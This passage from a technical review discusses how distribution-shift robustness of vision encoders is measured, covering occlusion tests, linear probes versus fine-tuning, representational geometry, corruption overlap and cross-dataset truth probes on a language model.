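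Replacing x̂ with an occluded image would turn the breakaway risk into a measure of robustness to occlusion that needs no labels. It would count how many occluded images end up nearer to another image than to their own originals, whereas the ratio R of Deperrois and colleagues averages distances.

Robustness to attacks is weak evidence of robustness to most other shifts. According to *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), increasing resistance to one kind of attack provably increases resistance to random noise, but no such guarantee exists for most corruptions because nobody has a mathematical description of the possible changes. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) concludes from experiments that the two are independent.

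### When "out-of-distribution" means a new probe

In many papers, "OOD accuracy" comes from a different procedure. Researchers freeze an encoder trained on one dataset, train a new linear probe on a second dataset with other classes, and test the probe on held-out images from that second dataset. These images are in-distribution for the probe, though they may be OOD for the encoder. The score measures how reusable the features are. It can't show whether a probe trained before a shift stays accurate after it, because the procedure trains a new probe on the second dataset.

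*An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025), a survey, distinguishes semantic shifts, which introduce new classes, from covariate shifts, which change the images but not the classes. A semantic shift requires a new probe, because the old one has no output for the new classes. An occlusion test with a matched probe falls between the two, because researchers train a probe on the occluded images but keep the same classes.

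Two studies of representational geometry, the shape and arrangement of each class's cloud of representations, show that the two kinds of test can disagree. In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They varied how strongly training changed the internal features, using a scale factor that makes the intermediate layers learn faster relative to the final one. They then tested each network on CIFAR-10C, a set of corrupted images of the same ten classes, and trained a new probe on CIFAR-100, which has 100 other classes.

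The new probe's accuracy had improved when the factor reached about 0.1, but it fell drastically at about 1.0. Accuracy on intact and corrupted CIFAR-10 images did not fall in this way. A researcher using only CIFAR-100 would conclude that the strongest feature learning ruins OOD generalisation, but would see no harm if they used only CIFAR-10C.

The second study tries to predict such failures from the original dataset alone. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, start from a formula for how many randomly chosen dimensions are needed to separate P classes:

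N = P·D / (Ψ(1 + R⁻²))

D is the effective number of dimensions in which each class varies. R is the spread of a class relative to the distance of its centre from the origin (this R is unrelated to the distance ratio of Deperrois and colleagues). Ψ ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when the network compresses each class more than is needed to separate the classes. A smaller D makes the trained classes easier to separate. But new probes tended to do worse on new classes when the network had a small D and Ψ, perhaps because it had kept only the features its original task needed.

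They tested this on published ImageNet networks that each come with two sets of weights, v1 and v2. The v2 weights are always more accurate on ImageNet. The table shows three of these networks, with new probes for car models and aircraft types.

| Network | Weights | D | ImageNet | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet-Y 400MF | v1 | 10.98 | 74.1% | 43.0% | 38.3% |
| | v2 | 9.16 | 75.8% | 33.5% | 22.4% |
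| ResNet-152 | v1 | 9.48 | 78.3% | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| | v2 | 9.14 | 82.3% | 40.6% | 23.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | v1 | 9.89 | 85.7% | 85.5% | 46.9% |
| | v2 | 8.32 | 88.6% | 88.9% | 55.2% |

Across 14 networks and nine datasets, choosing the weights with the higher D and Ψ was right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), while choosing those with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right in only 37%. For ViT-H/14, however, choosing by D and Ψ was right on only one of the nine datasets.

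The pattern did not hold for corrupted images. Accuracy on intact images was the best predictor there, though not a reliable one. In that setting the classes stay the same and nothing is retrained. An occlusion test also keeps the same classes, so there is no reason yet to expect D and Ψ to predict an occlusion curve.

### Different readouts on the same encoder

The choice of readout also affects what a shift test measures. Linear probes and nearest-neighbour classifiers leave the encoder unchanged, but full fine-tuning alters it. Dai and colleagues evaluate CODI with all three readouts on intact ImageNet images, but their occlusion test uses only nearest neighbours.

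Fine-tuning usually gives the highest accuracy on images like the training images. But Kumar and colleagues (2022) found in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that fine-tuning can do worse than a linear probe when the test images differ greatly from the training images. They also proved that, given good pretrained features, this happens for directions in which the training data do not vary.

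An invented example with two-pixel images shows the mechanism. The encoder computes z = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and pretraining has set b₁ and b₂ to 1. The readout predicts wz, and the correct answer is x₁ + x₂, so w = 1 is ideal. In every training image, the second pixel, x₂, is 0.

A linear probe changes only the readout weight w. It reaches w = 1, which also gives correct predictions for new images whose second pixel is not 0. Fine-tuning starts with w = 0 and adjusts w and the encoder weight b₁ together in small steps. It stops at about w = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27, because their product is 1 and the network is now correct on all training images. The other encoder weight, b₂, is still 1 because the second pixel is 0 in every training image. For the new image (0, 1), the network predicts 0.79 instead of 1, because w was adjusted to fit the larger b₁ and is now too small for the unchanged b₂.

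As a remedy, Kumar and colleagues propose training the linear probe first and then fine-tuning from there. In the example, w then starts at 1, where the error is already zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing. In their experiments, the two-step method gave better accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning on both familiar and shifted images.

Fine-tuning does not always do worse than linear probing. In the military-vehicle study, the fine-tuned CLIP model had a larger area under its occlusion curves than the linear probe. Occlusion may not be the kind of shift for which the proof predicts that fine-tuning will do worse.

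Later work supports the general concern. Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, cite the ImageNet-RIB benchmark, in which encoders pretrained on more diverse data lost more out-of-distribution accuracy through fine-tuning. Their own experiments use Pi0, a pretrained model that controls a robot arm from camera images and instructions. They fine-tuned it on one task after another while replaying examples of earlier tasks.

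After the model had learned further tasks, its success rate on earlier tasks hardly changed in familiar scenes. In scenes with changes such as new lighting, camera angles or backgrounds, it fell by an average of 16 to 48 percentage points, depending on the group of tasks. Testing only in familiar scenes would not have revealed this drop.

Ruiz and colleagues then fitted linear probes that estimate the position of the robot's gripper from the model's features. They trained and tested one kind of probe on familiar scenes, trained a second on familiar scenes and tested it on changed ones, and trained and tested a third on changed scenes. The second kind, which corresponds to a clean probe, did worst in 96.6% of cases. Probes trained on changed scenes recovered part of the loss, so some of that loss was a transfer gap.

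### Does occlusion robustness predict other kinds of robustness?

The most direct evidence comes from the overlapping score of Laugros and colleagues. They train one network on images with corruption 1, an identical one on images with corruption 2, and a third on clean images only. Let g_ij be the gain in retention on corruption j from training on corruption i. Then

overlap = max(0, ½(g₁₂/g₂₂ + g₂₁/g₁₁))

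If training on blur raises retention on blurred images by 40 points, and training on noise raises it by 20, the first ratio is one half. The overlap is 1 for identical corruptions and 0 when training on one corruption doesn't raise retention on the other.

Noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression overlapped considerably. Two ways of covering part of the image did not overlap with any of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. One was a randomly placed square in a single random shade, with sides of 50 to 120 pixels (5% to 29% of the area of a 224-by-224-pixel image). The other was a border 10 to 45 pixels wide.

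Laugros and colleagues also tested four versions of ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained for robustness. The table gives CE scores, for which lower is better.

| Network | Noise, blur and pixelation | Other seven corruptions | Border | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| SIN+IN | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
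| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

All four improved on ImageNet-C, but three of them did worse than the standard network on both covers, so a gain on ImageNet-C can come with a loss under occlusion. Across the five networks, the correlation between the average ImageNet-C score and the score on the square is −0.68. With so few networks, the 95% interval runs from −0.98 to 0.51, which is too wide to establish that the two kinds of robustness conflict.

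Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, extended this to 40 artificial corruptions and 21 networks. They sorted the corruptions into six categories according to their overlaps and measured each network's loss of accuracy on each corruption. On average, the losses correlated at 0.67 for pairs of corruptions in the same category and 0.10 for pairs in different categories. These averages make it unlikely that any one corruption can represent the rest, though they don't give a separate figure for covering patches.

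Groups of corruptions predict natural shifts better. Losses on ImageNet-C as a whole correlated at 0.86 with losses on ImageNet-V2, 0.64 with those on ImageNet-A and 0.57 with those on ImageNet-R. Taori and colleagues concluded, however, that robustness to artificial shifts predicts robustness to natural ones weakly at most. They first adjusted for standard accuracy, whereas Laugros and colleagues used unadjusted losses, which may explain part of the disagreement.

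Results on real photographs also suggest that occlusion is a separate problem. *OOD-CV-v2* (2023) sorts photographs by what is unusual about them, such as the object's shape, the weather or an occluder. A ResNet-50 fine-tuned on ordinary photographs was 83.9% accurate on similar ones, 71.5% in unusual weather and 58.5% under occlusion, its lowest result of the six conditions. PixMix, a method that mixes training images with other pictures, reduced the drop in accuracy in unusual weather from 12.4 to 9.7 points, but the drop under occlusion stayed at about 25 points.

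Other studies offer only indirect evidence. *Losing the Plot* (2025) tested chatbots on damaged charts. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed well with JPEG compression and covered corners, while Claude Sonnet 4's performance dropped sharply under blur, but the study does not report a correlation between the effects of occlusion and those of other damage. In robot experiments by Ruiz and colleagues, seven kinds of change caused failures at similar points in training, with average correlations of 0.73 and 0.82 in two of the four groups of tasks. None of the seven was occlusion, and the correlations compare stages of one model rather than different encoders.

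None of these studies measures the correlation between clean-probe occlusion curves and robustness to other shifts across a set of frozen encoders. Such a study would need to run every test on the same encoders and control for intact accuracy, because encoders with higher intact accuracy would tend to do better on every test. It would also need many encoders, since with 20, a measured correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.77. For real occlusion, it could use a fashion test set from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), which systematically varies occlusion, orientation, zoom and scale.

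### Truth probes in language models

Researchers also test linear probes on data unlike their training data when the probes try to detect whether a language model represents a statement as true. *How well do truth probes generalise?* describes about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, a model from 2023. Each probe was trained on one of 18 datasets, such as statements about the locations of cities, and then tested on the others, such as questions about film reviews. A probe's score is its accuracy divided by that of the best probe trained on the target dataset, which serves as the matched probe. In the middle and late layers, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% of the matched probe's accuracy, and the best recovered 92.8% on average. As in an occlusion test, this ratio needs a baseline, because random guessing already recovers 83% if the matched probe is right on 60% of two-choice questions.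 Unlike occlusion, a change of dataset can't be made gradually, so each pair of datasets gives a single number, and a failure doesn't show how large a shift the probe would have survived.
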